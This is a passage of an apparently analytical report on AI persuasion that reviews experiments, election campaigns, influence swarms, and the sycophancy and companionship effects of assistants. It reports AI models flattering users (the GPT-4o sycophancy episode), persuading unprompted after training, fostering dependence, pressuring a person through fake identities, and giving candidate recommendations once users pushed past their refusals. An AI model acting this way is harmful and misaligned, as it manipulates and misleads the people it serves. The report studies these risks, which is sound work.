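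The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. As in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, more claims went with more persuasion, but for a given number of claims, a larger share of false ones did not increase persuasion. A chatbot trying to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones, which could explain the falsehoods.

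This means that a party could mislead many voters without intending to lie, by asking its chatbot for as many facts as possible and not checking them. It also suggests that developers could make such systems more accurate without making them less persuasive. Imitation training did this for the open models, raising the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points without reducing persuasion. Accuracy rules would therefore reduce deception but do little to limit a chatbot's influence.

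### Personal targeting

*Personal targeting* means tailoring a message to what is known about its recipient. Studies disagree about how much this helps, largely because they compare different things.

In an experiment that other researchers often quote, Salvi and colleagues had people debate either a human or GPT-4, which sometimes had personal information about its opponent. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that its opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 81.7 per cent higher than with a human debater. This is an increase in the odds, not in the share of people, so if a third of people would have moved towards a human debater, just under half would have moved towards GPT-4.

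The comparison was also with human debaters, not with GPT-4 without personal information. Without that information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3 per cent, which could have been chance. Together, the two figures imply that the information itself raised the odds by about 50 per cent, but even this is very uncertain because each group had only 150 debates. *Tailored Truths* (2025) nevertheless summarises the study as showing that models were about 80 per cent more persuasive when they had their opponents' demographic details.

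The British experiments more usefully compared the same AI with and without personal information. That information could include someone's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. Personal information added 0.4 points on average, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. A conversation may already supply much of what a profile contains. Someone who opposes a new tax will usually say why, and the chatbot can respond to those reasons without knowing their age.

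Other studies compare targeted messages with a single message sent to everyone. *Tailored Truths* cites one in which choosing messages by a few demographic facts was 70 per cent more effective than using the best single message. A 70 per cent increase can still be a small number of points. If the best single message moved people by 2 points, for example, the targeted ones would move them by 3.4.

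Studies also differ in the kind of personal information they use. Jones and Bergen describe a study by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts in which GPT-4 could draw on seven demographic and three political facts about each reader, and its targeted messages were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. Sandra Matz and colleagues fitted messages to psychological traits, such as openness to new experiences, in four studies with 1,788 people, and these messages were more persuasive than generic ones. Personality may be more useful to a persuader than age or party, but Jones and Bergen warn that it is too early to conclude this because the two groups of studies differ in many other ways.

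One of these differences is what the researchers measured. In some of Matz's tests, people rated how persuasive a message seemed, whereas the British participants reported their own opinions before and after. Someone may like an advert that seems written for them and still not buy the product. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

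Targeting can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, and appeals tailored to the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones in both. A campaign with outdated information about its recipients might therefore do better with a generic appeal.

The British experiments deserve the most weight because they were by far the largest and isolated the effect of personal information. They suggest that a short profile of a person does little to make a single conversation more persuasive.

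### What a long history could add

Two years of conversations with a voter contain evidence of which arguments worked on her, while her age and party only suggest which ones might. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system designed to persuade the same person over several years. It stores past conversations, the person's current level of trust, the approaches that worked and how the person makes concessions. Its records might show, for example, that a woman listens when a decision affects her sister and is more likely to agree to something if it comes up twice. The system was built around artificial personas, so it doesn't show how well this would work on real people. Single-session experiments can't test this either, because they begin with no conversation history.

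In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version had summaries of the earlier conversations, another had the person's answers to a survey, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and became more willing to follow its advice, but they did not grow close to the personalised versions any faster. After the first session, they were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions than from the one without personal information.

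The version with a memory did show two possible advantages. Over the week, people's disclosures of personal details grew faster with it than with the version that had no personal information. In a final task, they also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions. The researchers had not planned either analysis, so both results need repeating. If the first is real, it could matter over several years, since every detail someone reveals gives the chatbot more to use in later conversations. Five days is too short to test this, and the chatbots were giving advice, not trying to change anyone's politics.

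### From one subject to another

A chatbot that became much better at one kind of persuasion might not improve at others. In Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group discussed public policy. A second divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real bonus on their choice. A third chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective but with a higher risk of side effects, and could give up part of a bonus for a trial supply.

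Compared with cards that also favoured one side, the chatbot was most effective in finance, less effective in public policy and least effective in health. Results in one subject did not reliably predict results in another. In health, the chatbot that was not explicitly told to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had.

The cards used for comparison may explain part of this ranking. The health cards claimed to quote reviews from a focus group and were unusually convincing, which made them harder to beat. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious there. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

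People were less likely to change their minds when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it spoke ill of other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations. For example, a chatbot may appeal to fear because the listener is already resisting, in which case the appeal did not cause the failure.

These differences make it risky to judge a model by a single test. A company that tested only how well each new model changes people's political opinions could miss a sudden improvement at selling bad investments.

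### Where a jump could still come from

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if its model, training, instructions and use of personal information were all chosen for maximum effect. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.5 points, enough to move someone from 20 to just below the midpoint. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in the 500 conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

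That is a lot of influence for one conversation, but anyone with access to the models and methods of early 2025 could have achieved most of it. Combining these methods is therefore unlikely to produce a further jump as large as the more extreme takeover stories require. The evidence on model size suggests that influence will also grow slowly, by about a point a year.

Cheap post-training makes sudden change more plausible, though mainly in who has a persuasive chatbot. If only five companies offered one that could move people by 9 points, and someone then published everything needed to make a small open model just as good, hundreds of parties, sects and fraudsters could have their own within a month. Each conversation would be no more persuasive than before, but the companies' safeguards would no longer apply. Each new owner would still have to find people willing to talk to their chatbot.

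A jump in persuasive strength would more likely come from methods that nobody has tested properly on people, such as practice on realistic simulated listeners or the use of long personal histories. The experiments so far give little reason either to expect such a jump or to rule it out. A year-long trial could settle part of the question by comparing a chatbot that retains every conversation with a volunteer to one that starts afresh each time.

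## Evidence from election campaigns and covert influence operations

In January 2024, the company Civox offered Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio, software that could phone tens of thousands of voters and talk to each of them using his talking points and sense of humour. When his campaign tried it, the software made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, but nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI volunteer, Diemer said in DT Next's August 2024 article *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't*. The calls rarely lasted long enough to show whether the software could persuade voters in a longer conversation.

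More than 30 companies had pitched AI tools to American campaigns, but only a handful of candidates were using them. Three of the companies said campaigns would buy their tools only if the public never found out.

### The 2024 elections

Many people had expected AI to affect elections far more than it did. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and one commentator warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a large survey in which 79 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

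Before the New Hampshire primary, automated calls imitated President Biden's voice, and Donald Trump later posted AI-made images of Taylor Swift endorsing him. But Simon and Altay conclude that the expected outsized effects never came, and that older influences, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered much more. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political adverts, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made adverts in the whole 2024 cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Total spending on the elections was over $15 billion, so AI-made adverts were a tiny share of it even if the group missed most of them.

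Realistic fakes also added less than people had feared, because cruder methods already worked. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) had pointed out that journalists and fact-checkers struggled less with deepfakes than with real pictures that someone had cropped or taken out of context. AI can also improve a video's quality without making viewers trust its source. Simon and Altay argue that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have much more impact than a sharp one posted by an ordinary user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it.

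Much of Simon and Altay's case rests on older research about how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. In 2017, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. They also ran nine new experiments, with the same result. In a later trial, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect. Other researchers removed political adverts from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on people's views of the candidates.

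These trials involved real voters in real campaigns, so they are better evidence about elections than a paid survey. They give strong reason to expect a chatbot's effect to shrink outside the laboratory too. But they tested adverts and ordinary campaign contact, so nobody can estimate from them how much of a long AI conversation's effect would remain.

### Demand and attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier had doubted the alarming predictions before 2024 began. They argued that more misinformation matters only if people want misinformation that they cannot already find, and there is little sign that they do. False stories are free and plentiful, yet the average internet user consumes very little of them. A small, very active group consumes most of them. Its members differ from other users in seeking them out, often because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. A man who believes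 that officials rig elections can already find more videos about it than he has time to watch, and software that produces another thousand does not give him more time.

Better fakes would also fail to reach most people, who get their news from a few well-known outlets. According to an estimate the three researchers cite, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance towards misinformation, because reliable news is so much more common. Suppose a woman reads 50 reliable articles for every misleading one. If AI doubles the appeal of the misleading ones and changes nothing else, she reads two for every 50, which is still less than 4 per cent of her reading.

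Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they accept that AI could do more harm elsewhere. In a footnote, they mention chatbots that might form relationships with people before misleading them, but they call this "entirely speculative" and do not discuss it further. That possibility has since become more important. People who enjoy talking to a chatbot can receive misinformation from it without wanting any.

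A lack of demand for false stories also doesn't protect anyone from a campaign that persuades with accurate ones. The point about attention is harder to rebut because it applies to both true and false messages.

### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

Two years later, American campaigns were much less cautious. They spent $187 million running AI-generated adverts for the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project had identified 33 such adverts in May, at least 164 by early September and 220 by mid-October. It finds them through news reports, AI disclaimers and AI visuals spotted in its own tracking (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). These methods could easily miss a realistic, unlabelled AI advert, and the group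 says its count is too low.

One AI advert showed the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed and three prominent left-wing politicians hiding inside a Trojan horse with a banner that read "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". After the vote, strategists and analysts said that AI adverts had not moved voters in any memorable way, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought many of the adverts were too absurd to work. One voter in Texas remembered only thinking that they were "so clearly fake".

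These are opinions, and the election results do little to test them. More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, and many of them lost, but they might have lost by more without the adverts. In Texas, supporters of Ken Paxton used AI adverts against both of his main opponents. He beat John Cornyn in the Republican primary and then lost to the Democrat James Talarico in November, but neither result shows how much the adverts affected the vote.

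Campaigns took up AI adverts very quickly. This made some advertising cheaper, but nobody has shown that it made advertising more persuasive. Fred Davis, who makes campaign adverts, said that a scene which once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000, IBTimes UK reported. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 voters will be unable to tell AI adverts from others, and that campaigns will tailor them to what each person does online. Experiments on personal targeting suggest that this tailoring would add little to the effect of any single message.

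### Text messages that answer back

An AI that texts with voters resembles the chatbots that beat debaters and canvassers more than an advert does. In 2026, a growing number of campaigns gave chatbots approved material and let them text with voters. The chatbots recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, said he had decided to use the chatbots even though he was "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to block some new data centres.

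A human nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies. One reason is that federal rules prohibit automated robocalls to mobile phones, so campaigns turned to text messages that a person has to start, though the process is otherwise close to automatic (KPBS, *The new robocall*, 2024). The chatbot can reply within 30 seconds in any language, according to the head of Convos, a texting company, in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Convos worked with 10 campaigns after its launch in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and by July it had about half that number.

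Vector Political, another of these companies, said in July that it had sent 2.5 million messages that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. CBS News reported that the totals had reached 3 million messages and 35,000 conversations by the end of October. A partner at the company had also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchanged ten or more texts with the chatbot. So 0.5 to 2 per cent of people would have had a long exchange, which fits the totals reasonably well. But all the figures come from the company, which has a product to sell, and nobody outside it seems to have checked them.

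Three million messages is also a small number for American politics. By one estimate in Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024), Americans received 15 billion political texts in 2022, about 50 for every phone. Vector Political's messages would have made up one in 5,000 of them.

Voters often had no right to know whether they were dealing with AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that no federal law governs the use of AI in elections and that most states do not require campaigns to disclose it. About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign adverts, but some do not require a label. Only 27 per cent of the AI adverts that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by mid-October were labelled.

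Disclosure might limit a chatbot's influence mainly by leading people to end conversations early or not start them. The people who hung up on Diemer's AI volunteer did so when it told them it was an AI. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot worked whether or not people thought it was human, but those people had already agreed to take part. Requiring every campaign chatbot to identify itself in its first message could therefore reduce its influence more than one would expect from the laboratory results.

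### From conversations to average effects

Vector Political's 3 million messages led to 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2 per cent. If each conversation moved the voter by 12.9 points, the average effect of the AI in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the average shift per message would be 0.15 points. If only 1.9 points remained some months later, as in the follow-up to those experiments, the average would be 0.02 points.

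Some voters may have received more than one message, however. If each voter received three, the 3 million messages went to 1 million voters. About 3.5 per cent of those voters would have had a conversation, and the average shift per voter would be 0.45 points.

The 12.9 points also come from paid participants who typically talked for 14 minutes, while someone who answers a campaign text may give it two. The people who reply may mostly be supporters already, or opponents who want to insult the candidate, and some of the chatbots only asked voters about their concerns. The true average is probably lower, but only a trial with real voters could show how much lower.

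The same calculation can be used to compare ways of increasing the effect.

| Change | Average shift per message (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Ten times more computing power used to train the model (adds 1.6 points per conversation) | 0.17 |
| Each conversation is twice as persuasive | 0.30 |
| Twice as many messages lead to a conversation | 0.30 |
| One message in ten leads to a conversation | 1.29 |

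Doubling the share of messages that lead to a conversation would help a campaign as much as doubling the persuasive effect of each conversation, but the share has much more room to grow. It could in principle rise 86-fold before reaching 100 per cent, while the effect could rise less than eightfold, because nobody can move more than 100 points on a 100-point scale. In practice, a campaign would probably gain more by improving its opening line than by using a more persuasive model.

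A weak message can also have as much total effect as a stronger one if it reaches many more people. An advert shown to all the recipients would need to move them by only 0.15 points to have the same total effect as the chatbot. Simon and Altay make a similar point about cost, citing Chen and colleagues' finding that traditional campaign methods are currently much easier to scale up than AI conversations.

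Campaigns could instead send more messages. Texts cost a few cents each, according to KPBS. At three cents each, 3 million texts would cost $90,000, or about $2.60 per conversation, which a large campaign could easily afford. If a chatbot had been set up to answer replies to all 15 billion political texts sent in 2022, and 1.2 per cent of the texts had led to conversations, it would have held about 175 million conversations, more than one for every two phones.

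That result is far-fetched, because people who receive 50 such texts tend to stop reading them, and rival chatbots would compete for the same voters. But it shows that the limit on exposure depends heavily on people's patience. An operator who overcame that limit could gain influence quickly without a better model, for example by controlling a chatbot that voters already consult. Eight per cent of American adults consulted chatbots for information about the 2026 election.

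### Networks of AI-run accounts

Another way around the limit is to join conversations that people are already having. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) warns of networks of fake accounts run by AI. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adjust immediately to people's reactions. The agents also need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

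Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages so that recommendation systems would spread them. Platforms could detect these accounts because real people rarely act so alike. AI agents can write in different styles, post at different times and use each community's slang, which makes them harder to distinguish from real members.

In a hypothetical online group, 400 people from one town discuss schools and roads. Over a year, 20 chatbots join, posing as ordinary members. One asks about bus times, another shares recipes, and they sometimes disagree with each other. Before a local vote on a new housing estate, 15 of them separately mention doubts about it. None of the residents agreed to talk to a political chatbot, but many now think that most of their neighbours oppose the estate.

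Schroeder and colleagues think this could work because people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence. Agreement among 15 people is informative only if they reached their views independently. If one operator controls all 15 accounts, their agreement is no more informative than one person's opinion, but residents can't tell that the accounts share an operator.

An operator could also surround one person with fake supporters of a particular view. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

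Swarms of AI-run accounts could contribute to both gradual and sudden change. Schroeder and colleagues imagine one operator managing thousands of personas, running millions of small tests and copying the most successful messages across the network at once. They also expect the accounts to stay in communities for a long time and shift discussion gradually. After years of reading doubts about courts and election officials, voters might accept a postponed election that they would once have resisted.

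Propaganda might influence people who never read it directly. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies its articles across hundreds of web addresses that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues believe the network mainly targets the software that collects text for training language models. If so, its claims could later reach people through the answers of an assistant they trust. The sites' poor design and low traffic suggest that the network aims to influence language models, but do not show that it succeeds.

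Schroeder and colleagues describe most of these harms as possible, especially where platforms profit from engagement. Fake accounts can bring in advertising money by inflating user counts, so platforms may be slow to remove them. Yet if people grew tired of talking to machines and left, the platforms would lose money. Schroeder and colleagues think companies would then act, but only enough to keep people using their services.

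### Why earlier operations had little effect

How much AI would add to such operations depends partly on why earlier ones achieved so little. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used human staff to run fake Twitter accounts. Only 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues do not call the operation a complete failure, since it also aimed to spread distrust, but they think the cost and slowness of human work held it back, and AI could reduce both.

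Another explanation, based on the argument about demand, is that few people were interested in what the accounts offered. In that case, a thousand times as many posts would mostly reach the same 1 per cent of users. Swarms might still do better if, like the newcomers in the town's group, they first gave people something they wanted. Researchers could choose between these explanations more easily if they knew whether AI-run accounts reach a wider range of people than the Russian ones did.

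The operations that AI developers have reported so far are a poor guide to whether AI manipulation would be sudden or gradual. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped an effort by Iranian operatives to place almost 100 false news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), the operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write the stories. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

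This operation was much simpler than a swarm. People appear to have run it and used ChatGPT to ghostwrite the stories. Nothing in Ahmed's account suggests that AI agents chose their own tactics or adapted to readers. But the operatives borrowed an audience and some credibility, which AI could not have given to an unknown account. We can't tell how many people they reached from the number of stories alone. A hundred articles with 500 readers each would reach at most 50,000 people across several countries, while one article repeated by a television station might reach millions.

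Political customers also paid private companies to run online propaganda before chatbots existed. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found about $60 million of these contracts between 2009 and 2020, which is probably an underestimate. AI allows such companies to write more for the same price. As with adverts, the first visible change may be cheaper production, whether or not anyone becomes easier to persuade.

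### Influence that nobody detects

A developer can see what people ask its own models to write, but not what they do with an open model on their own computers. It usually knows little about who reads the results and has no way to find out what those readers believe afterwards. The operations it catches may also be the clumsiest, so its reports may describe operations that are much less effective than the ones it misses. But the possibility of hidden operations is not evidence that any of them succeed.

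Ordinary users have few reliable ways to detect fakes either. In the tests Ahmed describes, popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. People are quite good at spotting false news, according to a combined analysis of studies in 40 countries that Simon and Altay cite, and tend instead to err by doubting true news.

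Fakes could make this worse without persuading anyone. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure, because news that fake accounts are everywhere gives people a reason to distrust real ones. KPBS reported that in 2026 about 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading AI-generated audio or video had affected the election. That figure does not show that the fakes changed any votes, but a study of votes alone would miss any damage the concern did to trust.

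Some effects on votes are too small to measure. Suppose AI texting raised a candidate's share of the vote by 0.15 percentage points among the people it targeted. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, a trial would need about 1.7 million voters who received the messages and 1.7 million who did not. Such a small effect would rarely change a result, but it could decide a very close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million, a margin of about 0.009 per cent.

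Large campaigns could run trials of this kind by choosing some voters at random and not texting them. But campaigns and the companies that text for them have little reason to publish the results. A company would lose customers if it reported that its chatbot didn't work, and a campaign with a chatbot that did work would help its opponents by telling them.

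## Evidence from everyday use of assistants and companions

People open an assistant because they want something from it, and many come back every day, so the company behind it already has an audience. By contrast, most people ignore a political campaign's text messages. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users.

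Many of these conversations are personal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33 per cent of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. They mostly used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent used a product designed for companionship. Estimates for American teenagers depend heavily on the question asked, ranging from 12 per cent who turn to chatbots for personal support to about 70 per cent who have used AI companions.

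### Chatbots as voting advisers

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT one evening in September 2026. Johnson explained that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Donald Trump's movement, and ChatGPT compared the candidates on issues he chose. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot might select facts that favour the side a voter already leans towards, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much. Johnson had noticed something similar, and called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser".

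Few voters did what Johnson did. In Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults, 8 per cent had consulted chatbots about the election, and 40 per cent of that group had asked for suggestions on how to vote. That is about 3 per cent of all adults, or roughly 8 million people. The number of people is still more than 200 times the number of conversations that Vector Political reported, and no campaign had to pay for their chats. More of these chatbot users asked where candidates stood (76 per cent) or whether something they had heard was true (71 per cent). Such questions may give a chatbot as much influence as a request for a recommendation, because the answers can determine what the voter thinks the choice is about.

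Chatbots often refuse to recommend candidates, but users can easily get around the refusals. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, journalists posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots for help. All five declined at first. When the journalists said they were in a hurry, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI listed candidates who matched the voter's stated politics, while Gemini did not. This is weak evidence of influence, since a voter who asks for the most left-leaning candidate in each race has already made the main decision. A chatbot can more easily influence people who are undecided, or who are voting in a local race that no newspaper has covered.

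Researchers have mostly tested whether chatbots answer voters' questions accurately. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, put realistic questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Across all subjects, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error. Results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three questions about voting, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

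Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had run part of the test through the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers replied that they had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. The comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot check it.

A study by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, found at least one factual error in 32.5 per cent of chatbot answers, according to Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). This is over six times the 5.1 per cent above, but the chatbots in that study were not necessarily worse. The share of answers with an error depends on the questions, what counts as an error, and the length of the answers. If each claim had a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, about 6 per cent of answers with three claims and 33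 per cent of answers with twenty would contain an error.

None of these rates measures persuasion. A wrong registration deadline can stop someone from voting without changing what they believe. Random errors would affect both sides, but they could hurt one side more if its supporters used chatbots more. Pew found that 11 per cent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4 per cent of older adults.

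Deliberate attempts to shape chatbots' answers are more likely to push them in one direction. NPR reported that campaigns and influence operations now write material specifically for chatbots to find and repeat. When users asked about attacks on a candidate, the chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy sources than usual.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

An assistant can also influence people without anyone intending it to. During post-training, a model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. If the score partly reflects what users like, the model can learn to agree with them, as Barnes expected.

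Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and training on user ratings can produce it. Suppose many people tell an assistant that they want to quit their jobs and start a business. If 70 per cent of them give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls the plan brave, and 60 per cent to one that asks about their savings, the training will favour the first reply, even if nobody decided that the assistant should encourage people to resign.

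In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), together they probably weakened the main scoring signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

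OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

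About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The episode shows how quickly one company can change the way an assistant treats hundreds of millions of people, even by accident. It also supports the view that people notice and correct such changes, although this one was conspicuous. If the model had become a little more agreeable with each update, users might have liked every version slightly more than the last, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to reverse the changes. OpenAI described how the model behaved, which is little evidence of how far anyone's beliefs or decisions changed.

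Other research confirms that many people prefer a sycophantic assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the one that agreed, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

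Developers can limit the problem by scoring replies on more than users' approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over someone's judgement, for example by asking it to settle a moral question, and used the scoring model to choose among up to 32 replies. This did not much change how often the assistant took over the person's judgement. That may be better than the result of scoring on approval alone, but a scoring model with so little effect will not fix the problem.

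### Persuasion without instructions

Sycophancy mostly reinforces what users already think. It would be more worrying if models tried to change people's minds without being asked. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested in two ways whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, would do this.

The researchers first adjusted the model's internal activity while it was running, to push it towards traits such as sycophancy, malice or persuasiveness. This slightly increased attempts to persuade on some subjects and reduced them on most others. They then trained the model further on examples of persuasion about harmless subjects. After this training, the model tried to persuade people more often without being told to, including on controversial and harmful subjects.

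A company that trained a model to sell kitchen equipment might therefore also get one that argues about vaccines. But the experiment counted attempts to persuade, not whether they changed anyone's mind, and results from a single model with 7 billion parameters may not apply to the much larger ones most people use. In the earlier research on political conversations, chatbots with no instructions to take a side had no measurable effect on opinions.

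Harmful behaviour can also appear in a system whose developers are trying to avoid it. Before their five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional. They rewrote its instructions to prevent this. A company that measured only how long people stayed in a conversation might not have seen it as a fault.

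### Trials that last for weeks

The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a trial to find out how companionship with an AI affects people. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest joked, claimed feelings and life experiences, and expressed interest in building a relationship, while the coldest was formal and did none of this. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions to talk to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others British policy. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

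Participants liked the warm versions best at first, but the novelty wore off. In the first conversation, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants with warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. Sadness grew over the month in all groups, but mostly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness at saying goodbye.

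About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. The effects were largest for moderately warm versions. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level, and models have been getting warmer.

The warm versions briefly improved people's mood but left their wellbeing no better or worse than the cold ones did. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The researchers suspect that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful.

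The trial's clearest effect on opinions concerned AI itself. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised agreement that AI seems conscious by 11 points and belief that it is conscious by about 5. A single conversation had no detectable effect on belief that AI is conscious when measured a month later. Nobody had told the models to argue that AI is conscious, and most participants still thought it was not. This is some of the best evidence that repeated contact can change a belief when one conversation does not. But the belief was about the AI people were talking to, and a warm manner might do much less to change their views on other subjects, such as taxation.

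Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar trial of sycophancy in the United States. For three weeks, 1,364 people discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

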